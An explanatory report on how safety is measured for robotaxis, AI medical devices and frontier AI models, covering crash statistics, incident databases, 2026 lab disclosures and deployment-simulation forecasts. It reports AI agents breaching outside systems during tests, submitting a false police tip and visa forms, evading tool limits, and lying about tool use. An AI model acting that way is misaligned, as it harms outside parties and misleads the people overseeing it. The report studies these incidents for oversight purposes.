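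Those intervals account only for chance. The larger uncertainty is which crashes to count. Police records leave out many crashes by human drivers, because the damage is below the legal threshold for reporting or because drivers don't want their insurance premiums to rise. Over half of all American crashes in 2019 went unreported, including about a third of those with injuries. A robotaxi company reports nearly every crash. To make the records comparable, three researchers read every account and asked, "Would a reasonable person have reported this incident to police" if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name on it. The result depends heavily on these judgments. The middle row of the table is the published comparison, and the other two rows are calculated from the same paper's counts.

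| Waymo driverless crashes included | Crashes | Per million miles | Against the human rate of 4.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every crash in the cleaned federal data | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Those a person would or might report | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Only those a person would clearly report | 25 | 0.5 | 88% lower |

The top row unfairly compares every bump a Waymo car had with only the human crashes that were reported to police. A careless reader of the federal files would calculate the same figures, which make Waymo look nearly twice as dangerous as a human driver.

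The researchers may have erred in both directions when judging which crashes were reportable. Federal data showed police involvement in only 68% of the crashes they classed as clearly reportable, so they may have counted too many against the cars. They may also have counted too few injury crashes. Across all companies, they excluded 40 of 95 (42%), including cases where someone complained of pain but left the scene, whereas a third of injury crashes involving human drivers go unreported. That gap could reduce the 81% difference but is too small to overturn it.

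Other researchers, including Waymo's, instead add an estimate of unreported crashes to the human total. Teoh and colleagues object that this assumes the crashes people don't report are like the minor ones that robotaxi companies do report. Making both corrections would adjust for the same thing twice and make the cars look safer than they are. Jang notes that an analysis of liability insurance claims, which doesn't rely on police reports, also found substantial reductions for Waymo. The three methods have different weaknesses but all found a reduction, so the direction of the finding is fairly secure even if the percentage isn't.

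The results by city show how much of the percentage can come from the benchmark. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human one in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that uneven police reporting may be responsible, and the figures support this. Waymo's own rate was not much higher in San Francisco than elsewhere. The human rate there was about half that of Phoenix. For injury crashes, which people report more consistently, the reductions in the three cities were 81%, 77% and 76%. (In Austin, Waymo did about as well as human drivers, on the strength of two crashes.)

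Some of the difference has little to do with how the cars drive. About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people in them to hurt. Jang looked at crashes from all driverless car companies and found an injury in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66% for human drivers. Jang calculated that empty cars explained about 42% of that gap. An estimate of total harm should include this benefit, but a measure of how well the cars avoid collisions should correct for it. Waymo's crashes also tended to happen on slower roads. Nearly half were where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or lower, compared with 8% of the human ones, and nobody publishes the mileage by speed limit needed to correct for this.

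Another objection is that the average human driver is too easy to beat. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and Streetsblog USA calls this bar "way too low". Teoh and colleagues accept that beating it doesn't make a car safe, but defend the comparison because it describes the driving that robotaxis would replace. That seems right for deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but a regulator choosing between two companies needs to compare them with each other, and the data don't permit that. For example, Cruise had 41 reportable driverless crashes before it stopped operating, but without its mileage, nobody outside the company can tell whether that was a high or low rate.

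We can't yet tell from this whether the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, for the reason Kalra and Paddock gave. Waymo's fleet drove those 50 million miles without a fatal crash, but a fleet with the human fatal crash rate in the IIHS study would have had a one-in-three chance of doing the same.

Jang's method works without mileage data by comparing the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. In ordinary traffic, every rear-end collision has one driver who hits and one who is hit, so human drivers strike and are struck equally often. In the more serious rear-end collisions, driverless cars struck another vehicle 0.12 times for each time one struck them (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23). Single-vehicle crashes and crashes during a turn across oncoming traffic also made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. The method works for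 every company that files reports, but it can't measure risk, because a company could reduce its share of single-vehicle crashes by having many more of every other kind.

### Disengagement reports

Before there were enough driverless miles to study crashes, the best-known number about self-driving cars was the number of disengagements. California's legislature allowed testing in 2012, and Autoblog's *No sleeping in your autonomous car, warns California* (2014) describes the DMV's rules, which required a log of when and why the autonomous function was shut off. Each company had to send the DMV a yearly report of its disengagements and test miles. The DMV published these reports, so readers could easily rank the companies by disengagements per mile.

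Under the definition in the California State Assembly's paper, a disengagement occurs when the technology detects its own failure and switches off, or when safe operation requires the test driver to take over. In the second case, the driver judges whether safety requires a takeover, and the company then makes its own judgement when it decides what to log. A company that tells its drivers to intervene whenever they feel uneasy will have more disengagements than one that tells them to wait and see what the car does, but probably fewer crashes, so the count can rise when risk falls.

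The number of disengagements a company reports also depends on where it tests. Suppose a car needs help once every 10,000 miles in a quiet suburb and once every 1,000 miles downtown. A company that drives 10,000 miles in the suburb should expect one disengagement. If it moves half of that driving downtown, it should expect 5.5 with the same car. A company that wants to find its car's faults ought to test on hard streets, but ranking companies by disengagements rewards them for avoiding those streets.

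Adding up the miles doesn't help much, because the reports leave out simulation, private roads, other states and commercial service. A company's driving therefore disappears from them as it starts to carry paying passengers in large numbers. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) describes the reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The agency had by then published them for about a decade and was proposing to abolish them.

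### What replaced them

The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, some effective immediately and others in stages (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). They end disengagement reports and require companies to report immobilizations, system failures, hard braking, miles travelled and crashes. Every requirement except the one for hard braking covers commercial service as well as testing. The table applies the three tests from the start of this report to each measure.

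| Measure | Does it change with risk? | Is it unaffected when use grows? | Does it hold up when it is used to judge a company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immobilizations | Yes for blocked roads and delayed ambulances, less so for crashes | Only per mile | Weakly: remote staff can get a car moving in ways that don't count |
| System failures | Partly: bad driving without a malfunction may not count | Only per mile | Weakly: the company diagnoses its own failures |
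| Hard braking | Unclear: both a late reaction and a good emergency stop count | Only per mile | Weakly: a car can brake just below the threshold |
| Miles travelled | No, it measures exposure | No, by design | Fairly well, though inflating it would lower every rate |
| Crash reports | Yes, above the damage threshold | Only per mile | Fairly well: police, insurers and the other driver often know too |

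Mileage is probably the most valuable addition, although on its own it measures only activity. Without it, none of the other four could pass the second test. California will be able to calculate crash rates for companies that have never published their mileage, and for commercial driving as well as testing. The crash reports follow the federal format as amended in June 2025, and companies must file them even if the federal government drops its order.

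Under the new definition, an immobilization is a stop in a live traffic lane from which a driverless car can't continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, either on the spot or remotely. The DMV used to learn of these from social media and the news. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights, and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call. It is unclear how many of those stops would count as immobilizations. According to the Assembly's paper, the cars eventually finished their trips, and the rules distinguish a remote driver from a remote assistant, who only advises the car. On a plain reading, a car that blocks an intersection for ten minutes and then moves off on an assistant's advice was not immobilized. A car that activists disable by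 putting a traffic cone on its hood, as happened in 2023, may well count.

The "system failure" category keeps the more objective half of the old "disengagement" category. A company must report when a test driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably. This no longer penalizes companies for having cautious drivers, which is an improvement, but it may also exclude some of the most informative cases. For example, if a car turns into the wrong lane while every component is working, that might not count as a system failure.

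The hard-braking rule has the most exact definition. It counts an event if the car slows by more than 5 metres per second squared (about 0.5 g) for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or above. Hard braking is plausibly linked to harm. In 2023 NHTSA investigated complaints that Cruise cars braked hard unnecessarily and that other drivers ran into them, and it closed the case the next year after a software recall. Companies must also report what kind of object the car's software identified as the reason for braking, which could help distinguish braking for a phantom obstacle from braking for a child in the road.

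The rule's speed limit is harder to defend as a guide to city driving, because at least 31 of Waymo's 64 reportable crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads where the rule would not count hard braking.

No published data yet show whether any of the new measures predicts injuries better than disengagements did. A test would check whether fleets or software versions with more hard braking or more failures per mile later injure more people per mile. Thirty-six companies have permits to test with a driver, but most drive too little to have many injuries. Waymo drives enough, with 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, but the hard-braking rule exempts its commercial service.

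## Incident reports from medical devices, public databases and frontier AI developers

Few incident reports come with a measure of use like California's mileage figures. American manufacturers must report certain failures of their medical devices, but the reports don't show how often people used the device. Public databases of AI incidents rely mainly on press coverage. Much of what the public learned in 2026 about misbehaviour by the most capable models came from their developers, who had no clear duty to disclose it.

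### AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries linked to their medical devices. They must also report any malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, so the rule covers one kind of near miss. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined the reports this system collected about AI devices between 2010 and 2023. It linked 823 devices to 943 reports: 857 of malfunctions, 84 of injuries and two of deaths.

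According to the paper, fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. The 98% figure doesn't fit the paper's table, which sorts the reports by FDA product code. The top four codes have 776 of the 943 reports, or 82%, and because one code can cover several devices, the top four devices can't have a larger share than that. Reports are still very concentrated, with 63% coming from a bioMérieux machine that identifies microbes (319) and a DarioHealth blood glucose monitor (275). But it is doubtful that reports are more concentrated for AI devices than for other devices.

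Either product could have a long list of reports without being dangerous. Babic and colleagues point out that the manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting, and the two reported deaths support this. Both people used the DarioHealth monitor, and their spouses contacted the company. One death was unrelated to the device. The other user had many health problems, and nothing suggested that the monitor was involved. The FDA reserves the "death" category for cases where the reporter believes the device caused or may have caused the death, but DarioHealth filed both reports under it. A company this cautious probably reports most of its ordinary faults too, and a competitor that files fewer reports will look safer. Many of the monitor's 231 malfunction reports also attributed the problem to the user, including one who had used an expired cartridge of test strips.

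The WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets hospital staff monitor patients' hearts remotely, has only two incident reports. In both, emergency alerts failed to reach the people meant to receive them. Neither patient was seriously harmed, but another failure like this could kill someone. A regulator who ranked products by number of reports would put this one near the bottom.

All 943 reports also omit the location of the event, and about a third omit the date, so analysts can't include those in a trend by event date. Location matters more for AI than for most devices, because a model that works well in one hospital may do badly in another with different patients. Missing locations aren't specific to AI, since the location field is empty in 90% of reports for devices in general.

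### Failures that nobody would report

Better reporting forms wouldn't help with faults that can't be seen in a single patient. Suppose a device estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. This isn't a malfunction, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if only 30 of 100 patients given that estimate have the disease, the device is badly wrong, and a doctor who saw three of them couldn't tell.

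Faults like this can develop after release if the patients change, or if the relationship between their characteristics and their illnesses changes. This loss of accuracy is called drift. Unrepresentative training data can cause similar faults from the first day. Babic and colleagues describe a hypothetical skin cancer detector that relies on the contrast between a mole and the skin around it, and therefore raises more false alarms for paler patients. Each false alarm looks like an ordinary mistake, and only a comparison of many patients would reveal the pattern. A device could lose accuracy in hundreds of hospitals without anyone having an event to report. Doctors who find a tool useless may also stop looking at it, which isn't a reportable event either.

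Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers tell the FDA every three months about major changes to a device's training data or conditions of use. These reports would show the regulator where to look for drift, but someone would still have to measure accuracy.

In most other countries, researchers would struggle even to count the reports about AI devices. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 regulators' databases and found that most don't mark which devices use AI. The FDA compiles a separate list of AI devices by hand, but its criteria for including a device are unclear.

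### Clinical studies and recalls

Recalls may be a better sign of danger than reports, because someone has to judge a problem serious enough to act on. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 AI devices that the FDA authorised between November 1995 and August 2024. By the end of that period, 43 (4.8%) had been recalled, half of those within about 15 months of authorisation. The researchers asked whether devices without a clinical study were more likely to be recalled.

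| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Estimated chance of recall within a year for a typical device (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.7% (1.2–12.7%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.9% (1.6–16.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.4% (1.6–19.2%) |

The raw recall rate was three times as high for devices without a study as for devices with one. But devices without studies may differ in other ways, so Ren and colleagues fitted a statistical model of the time to recall that included more than 30 characteristics. Because there were only 43 recalls, they chose a model that shrinks weak effects towards zero. In this model, most of the difference disappeared, as the last column of the table shows.

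For devices with missing study information, the hazard ratio was 1.39, which means that at any given time their chance of recall was 39% higher than that of similar devices with a study. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with a slightly lower chance or a much higher one. The paper presents this as a finding of increased risk because its authors had decided to accept any effect with at least an 80% probability of being real, which is a lenient standard for a headline result. The evidence of increased risk is much stronger for devices that combine software with hardware, which had a hazard ratio of 4.45 (interval 1.92 to 10.66) compared with software alone. Hardware failures may explain some of that difference.

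In the same study, Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's incident reports and the safety notices of 18 European countries, and found nothing in either for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Devices with an FDA report but no European notice had a higher recall rate than devices with neither, 17% compared with 2.7%. It's unclear whether those reports gave any warning, because the researchers counted reports whether they came before or after the recall, and a recall can prompt users to report problems.

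Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. A careful company may recall a device for a fault that a careless one would ignore, and so look worse on this measure too.

### Annual totals in public databases

The best-known totals of AI incidents come from the AI Incident Database. People submit news stories to it, and stories about the same event count as one incident. By October 2025 it contained about 1,200 incidents based on 5,300 reports, according to Abraham and colleagues. Stanford's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, publishes the number of incidents for each year. Its 2025 edition reported 233 for 2024, up 56.4% from 2023.

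This figure is the number of events that somebody considered AI incidents, that journalists covered, and that a contributor submitted, so it depends on which topics are in the news. Deepfakes make up about a quarter of the incidents (296 of roughly 1,200), and most of those date from 2023 or later. If a newspaper assigned a reporter to deepfake scams, the annual total could rise noticeably even if the number of scams stayed the same.

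Sources also differ in what they count as one incident. One entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents in the news, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), covers unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, which Anthropic counted as three incidents. The entry, whose summary was written by AI, is dated 1 September but places the events between April and July, so a chart by entry date would show them too late.

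Publishing incident counts can also attract press coverage that raises later counts. Abraham and colleagues describe a blog post on the AI Incident Database's website that claimed fraud using deepfakes was now "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian published an article with a headline about deepfake fraud on an industrial scale and attributed the claim to a "study". Such an article makes editors more interested in deepfake fraud, and their stories may then enter the database as new incidents.

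### Deepfakes and GitHub stars

Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues used GitHub stars as a stand-in. They counted the stars, a kind of public bookmark, that users had given to eight major deepfake projects on the code-sharing website. They halved each star's weight every 24 months, on the assumption that people gradually stop using old tools. They then modeled incidents as rising in proportion to this weighted total, while also allowing for Google searches for "deepfake", a measure of public attention. They treated any incidents above the modeled number as a sign of higher risk.

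An algorithm that detects lasting shifts in a series then identified one in March 2022. The adjusted signal stayed above its long-run average for 43 months, through September 2025. The raw count stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. Abraham and colleagues argue that the adjustment made the change visible a year earlier than the raw count did.

That could be right, but the stars can't establish it. They are reasonable evidence that more programmers had become interested in these tools, but they don't measure use. One person may star a project and never run it, while another makes thousands of videos. Many people use commercial apps and websites, which don't need a GitHub account. If a popular new app increased the number of deepfakes tenfold while the number of stars stayed the same, the additional incidents would appear in the model as greater danger per deepfake, even though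 only the number of deepfakes had changed.

Abraham and colleagues repeated the analysis with half-lives of 6 and 12 months and with other settings, and the break remained, so the result doesn't depend on the details of the model. But every version used GitHub stars, so these checks can't show whether stars were a good choice. They acknowledge that their results describe reporting relative to the availability of tools, not risk adjusted for use.

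Their explanation for the date is even weaker. They link the break to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but both came out in 2023, more than a year after the break. Because there were so few incidents in early 2022, a fall in the expected number could also have produced part of the break without any rise in actual incidents. The case supports the modest conclusion that reports of deepfakes became much more common in the early 2020s and have stayed common. It is unknown whether a typical deepfake became more likely to hurt someone.

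### The threshold in California's law

Three of SB 53's four categories of "critical safety incident" require actual harm, although the law was meant to make the public less dependent on the press for news of serious failures. Two cover death or injury, one after someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the other after a developer loses control of a model. The third covers harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a billion dollars of damage. The fourth is the deception category, which has an exception for tests and a condition about catastrophic risk.

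In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, disclosed a breach of its systems. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents had caused the breach during an internal test.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The first three categories were easy to rule out because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below a billion dollars. The fourth applies only if several conditions are all met. Arnold and Llerena thought it arguable that the agents had deceived OpenAI. They also thought the exception for tests arguably didn't apply, because the test during which the breach happened had a different purpose. The last condition was the hardest to meet because the breach fell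 far short of mass injury or destruction.

Arnold and Llerena also object that the definition reverses the order of reporting and investigation. Someone has to investigate an event to decide whether it demonstrates greater catastrophic risk, but the report is supposed to give the state the information it needs to investigate. If a law requires reports only after deaths or enormous damage, the government will mostly learn about events it would have heard about anyway.

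*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment led by Scott Singer, describes the purpose of SB 53 as producing evidence about AI risks for future policy. The law did poorly by that standard in the summer of 2026. California's official count of critical safety incidents will not include the breach, even though it was the best-known failure of a frontier system that year. The count may also be low because companies aren't reporting what they should. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

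OpenAI notified the European Union of the same breach. By August, the company was asking California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards", Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

### What companies disclosed in 2026

The breach prompted other developers to search their own records. On 30 July Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company looked for them. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while preparing transcripts for outside researchers, it noticed a group that the search had missed, which included a fourth incident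 from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had also reported an incident from its own testing. In 9 of 43 test runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond what the test allowed and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Unusually, these disclosures include a denominator, but the resulting rates differ widely.

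| Source | Incidents | Transcripts or runs | Incidents per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute's test | 9 | 43 | about 209,000 |
| Anthropic's first search | 3 | 141,000 | about 21 |
| Anthropic's widest search | 4 | 481 million | about 0.008 |

The highest rate is about 25 million times the lowest. Some of the difference comes from the definitions, since the Institute counted any unsanctioned action that affected outsiders and Anthropic counted only unauthorised access. Most of it comes from the denominators. The Institute deliberately gave the model internet access and a hacking task, with its usual cybersecurity safeguards off, so the model had an opportunity to cause trouble in every run. There was probably no such opportunity in most of the 481 million transcripts. The Institute's figure is also imprecise, because 9 in 43 is compatible with a true rate of about 11%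 to 35% for that test. None of the three figures is the chance that an ordinary conversation with Claude will end in a break-in.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four types of less serious behaviour: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies, which Anthropic notified. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

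One of the forms was a tip about an unsolved murder. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It reached a Philadelphia police website and submitted false information about a killing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them. Most of the delay was in detection, though the complaint is understandable. Anthropic found the tip in late September and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). A shorter legal deadline that starts at discovery would therefore have saved a week or two at most.

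Hoefer also describes a model that was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. These applications could be counted as one incident because they had one cause, as two because they happened in two months, or as 20, one for each application. The choice would considerably change a yearly total.

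Ranking developers by these disclosures would be a mistake. Meta has also disclosed unauthorised access by its systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to an earlier incident involving a German website, which OpenAI hadn't disclosed. Anthropic has described more separate episodes than either company. Its models may misbehave more often, or it may have searched harder and published more, as DarioHealth perhaps did with its glucose monitor. Finding out which explanation is right would require a comparable search at each company.

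Downloadable models leave another gap in incident reporting. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) point out that developers can't observe incidents when their models run on other people's computers. Even a fully candid developer couldn't report those incidents, so Matias and Zhang want reporting to extend to the firms that run models and build products with them.

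### Whether to require reports of near misses and tests

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that the law should require companies to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. It points out that the public learned about recent incidents only because companies, government testers or independent researchers chose to reveal them. The argument for covering tests is especially strong because developers use their most capable models internally before anyone else gets them, sometimes with safeguards turned off, so new kinds of failure are likely to appear there first.

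A spokesperson for the state's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every security breach at an AI developer. That is sensible as a general principle, because too many trivial reports can bury the important ones. A state office responsible for catastrophic AI risk would learn little from a report that an AI company's employee had clicked on a phishing email. But GovAI isn't asking for reports of every security problem, and the breach at Hugging Face was very different from a phishing email.

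Federal guidance from October 2026 makes this distinction fairly well. In Hoefer's account, a "control incident" occurs when an AI agent compromises the limits its operator has set by taking significant actions that nobody instructed, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system, a control incident originates with the AI system. The guidance separately defines a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Companies don't have to follow the guidance, although the White House's new AI task force has said that developers must disclose incidents immediately.

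"Significant" is harder to define. The incidents in Anthropic's October account range from running commands on someone else's server to using link shorteners, and a rule that covered the link shorteners could produce an enormous number of reports. As a rough indication of scale, the initial scan flagged 9.2 million of 481 million transcripts, and only four incidents of the most serious kind came out of them. One solution would be to require prompt individual reports of serious cases and occasional summaries of the rest. Arnold and Llerena suggest something similar, with longer deadlines for events that don't need an urgent response.

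Fear of lawsuits also discourages candid reports. GovAI recommends trying "safe harbor" arrangements, which give companies some legal protection if they report early and honestly. Such protection could raise the reporting rate considerably.

### What a single report can show

Incident reports are much better for finding new kinds of failure than for measuring how common they are. A single well-documented case proves that a failure can happen, even without a count of total uses. Before 2026, a tester might not have thought to check whether an agent would look for a real government form when the practice copy failed to load, but any developer can now build that situation into a test. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists discovering new risks and preventing repeated harms among the main uses of such reports, and counts near misses as incidents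 for this purpose.

Reports can also reveal causes that don't show up in a count. Anthropic's four break-ins all happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Correcting that error would help prevent a fifth case. The British incident had a different cause: the testers had deliberately turned on internet access, as they routinely did at the time. The Institute has since ended that practice. In medicine, many of the errors by bioMérieux's machine seem to come from gaps in its library of known microbes, which the company can fix.

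But investigators need evidence to find a cause, and companies can limit their access to it. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the breach at Hugging Face. Mission Local reports that they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. GovAI wants the law to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and to specify which records developers must keep for them.

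## Whether test results predict what happens after release

Developers turn failures like these into tests and publish the scores when they release a new model. After the breach at Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases. GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September 2026, never did. These results make it natural to expect far fewer break-ins when customers use Astra. A few studies have now checked whether such forecasts about behaviour outside the test matched what happened.

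### Stress tests and frequency estimates

A stress test asks whether a failure can occur, so the tester looks for the inputs most likely to cause it. A frequency estimate asks how often the failure will occur, which requires inputs like the ones real users send. A sum connects the two:

*failure rate in use = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …*

Each *w* is the share of real use that falls into one kind of situation, and each *f* is the chance that the model fails there. A stress test measures *f* for a few situations the tester picked. Suppose a model fails on 30% of a set of difficult prompts, and one conversation in 10,000 contains a prompt like that. Those prompts cause 3 failures per 100,000 conversations. If someone posts the method online and such prompts become ten times as common, they cause 30 failures per 100,000 conversations, but the test score is still 30%.

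Failure rates in tests can be very different from failure rates after release. OpenAI's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, include scores on "Challenging Prompts", which are real conversations that led earlier models to misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compare these scores with the failure rates they measured in ChatGPT. GPT-5.4 failed on 16.9% of the test prompts about graphic violence and 6.7% of those about sexual content. But in use, it produced disallowed sexual content about eight times as often as disallowed violence (110.2 versus 13.7 per 100,000 replies).

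Stress tests are still the right tool for some questions. If a failure could kill thousands of people, an overseer needs to know that it can happen, and would be foolish to wait for data on how often it does. A stress test can also give the wrong failure rate but still show correctly whether a new model is better or worse than the last one. OpenAI's study also tested whether stress tests predict the direction of such changes.

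### Replaying real conversations

In a five-step method called deployment simulation, OpenAI shows a new model the conversations that people had with the old one to see what the new model would have replied.

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and delete everything that follows.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
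3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed before.
4. Have another model grade each reply for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare.

Williams and colleagues applied this method to four of OpenAI's models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the others concern honesty, such as inventing the results of a tool. Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind; for the earlier models, the researchers worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted.

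OpenAI ran the study on its own models, with its own data and graders. The data came only from ChatGPT users who let the company use their conversations to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, OpenAI's employees, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding tool Codex, and products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. Someone planning a crime has a reason to choose a temporary chat, so the excluded traffic may well be worse than the rest. The rates cover only part of the models' use, and nobody outside the company can say how large that part is.

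Using the same graders before and after release can also hide their mistakes. A grader that misses half of all lies will miss half both times, so the forecast will still look accurate.

### What the forecasts got right

Williams and colleagues tested whether the simulation could predict if a misbehaviour would become more or less common from one model to the next. They concentrated on cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 92% of these cases, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts.

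Those percentages come from 13 cases. The simulation was right in 12 and Challenging Prompts in seven. The simulation was right in all five cases where they differed, but three of those concern extremist content, where every model had scored 0% on Challenging Prompts, the best possible score, so that test could only predict a tie. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine out of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. If the small changes are included as well, the simulation was right in 20 out of 27 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

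The extremism test result stayed at zero through four models, while the rate in use went from 0.1 per 100,000 replies to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6. The behaviour was always rare, and some of that movement may be chance. Still, an official who saw only the test scores would not have known that the rate in use had changed.

Predicting the actual rate is harder. Across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which measures errors as ratios. Much of that correlation comes from the differences between categories. Fabricated facts are always far more common than extremist propaganda, and any method that reflects this will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the rates in the paper give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation, compared with 0.87 for simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2.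 The typical error was also about the same for both, a factor of roughly 1.5.

### What they missed

That assumption of no change was the study's main benchmark, and the simulation didn't beat it. The simulation's predictions were closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). The table shows how widely the results varied, in bad replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
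|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was most accurate for lies about tools, in the first row, which more than tripled, almost exactly as predicted. It was least accurate for calculator hacking, in the last row, where the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this behavior would nearly disappear, but it tripled, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

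A few rows like these decided the overall result. The study scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real count, using the formula

*score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] ÷ N*

where *p* is the forecast rate, *K* is the number of bad replies and *N* is the number of replies checked. Lower is better. An error on a common behaviour costs much more than an equally large one, in ratio, on a rare behaviour. The simulation would have beaten the assumption of no change if the researchers had left out fabricated facts, and would have lost badly if they had left out lying about tools. One new model, with 20 behaviours, is too little to settle which method is better.

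Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed a lot, giving the more accurate prediction for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates moved by a factor of 1.5 or more. An overseer most needs to hear about changes of this kind, but nobody knows before release which behaviours will change that much. When the simulation predicts a large fall, as it did for calculator hacking, the overseer has to decide whether to believe it without knowing whether the behaviour is one of those.

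The strength of the evidence also depends on when the forecasts were made. The researchers registered their first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. These forecasts did not clearly beat either the assumption of no change (p = 0.64) or Challenging Prompts (p = 0.13). After the release, the team improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before any of them looked at the outcomes. The new set did beat Challenging Prompts (p = 0.006). The researchers then found a copying error that had made Challenging Prompts look worse than they were, and correcting it weakened the result to p = 0.047. To their credit, they published all three stages, and they say the last figure should not count as confirmation.

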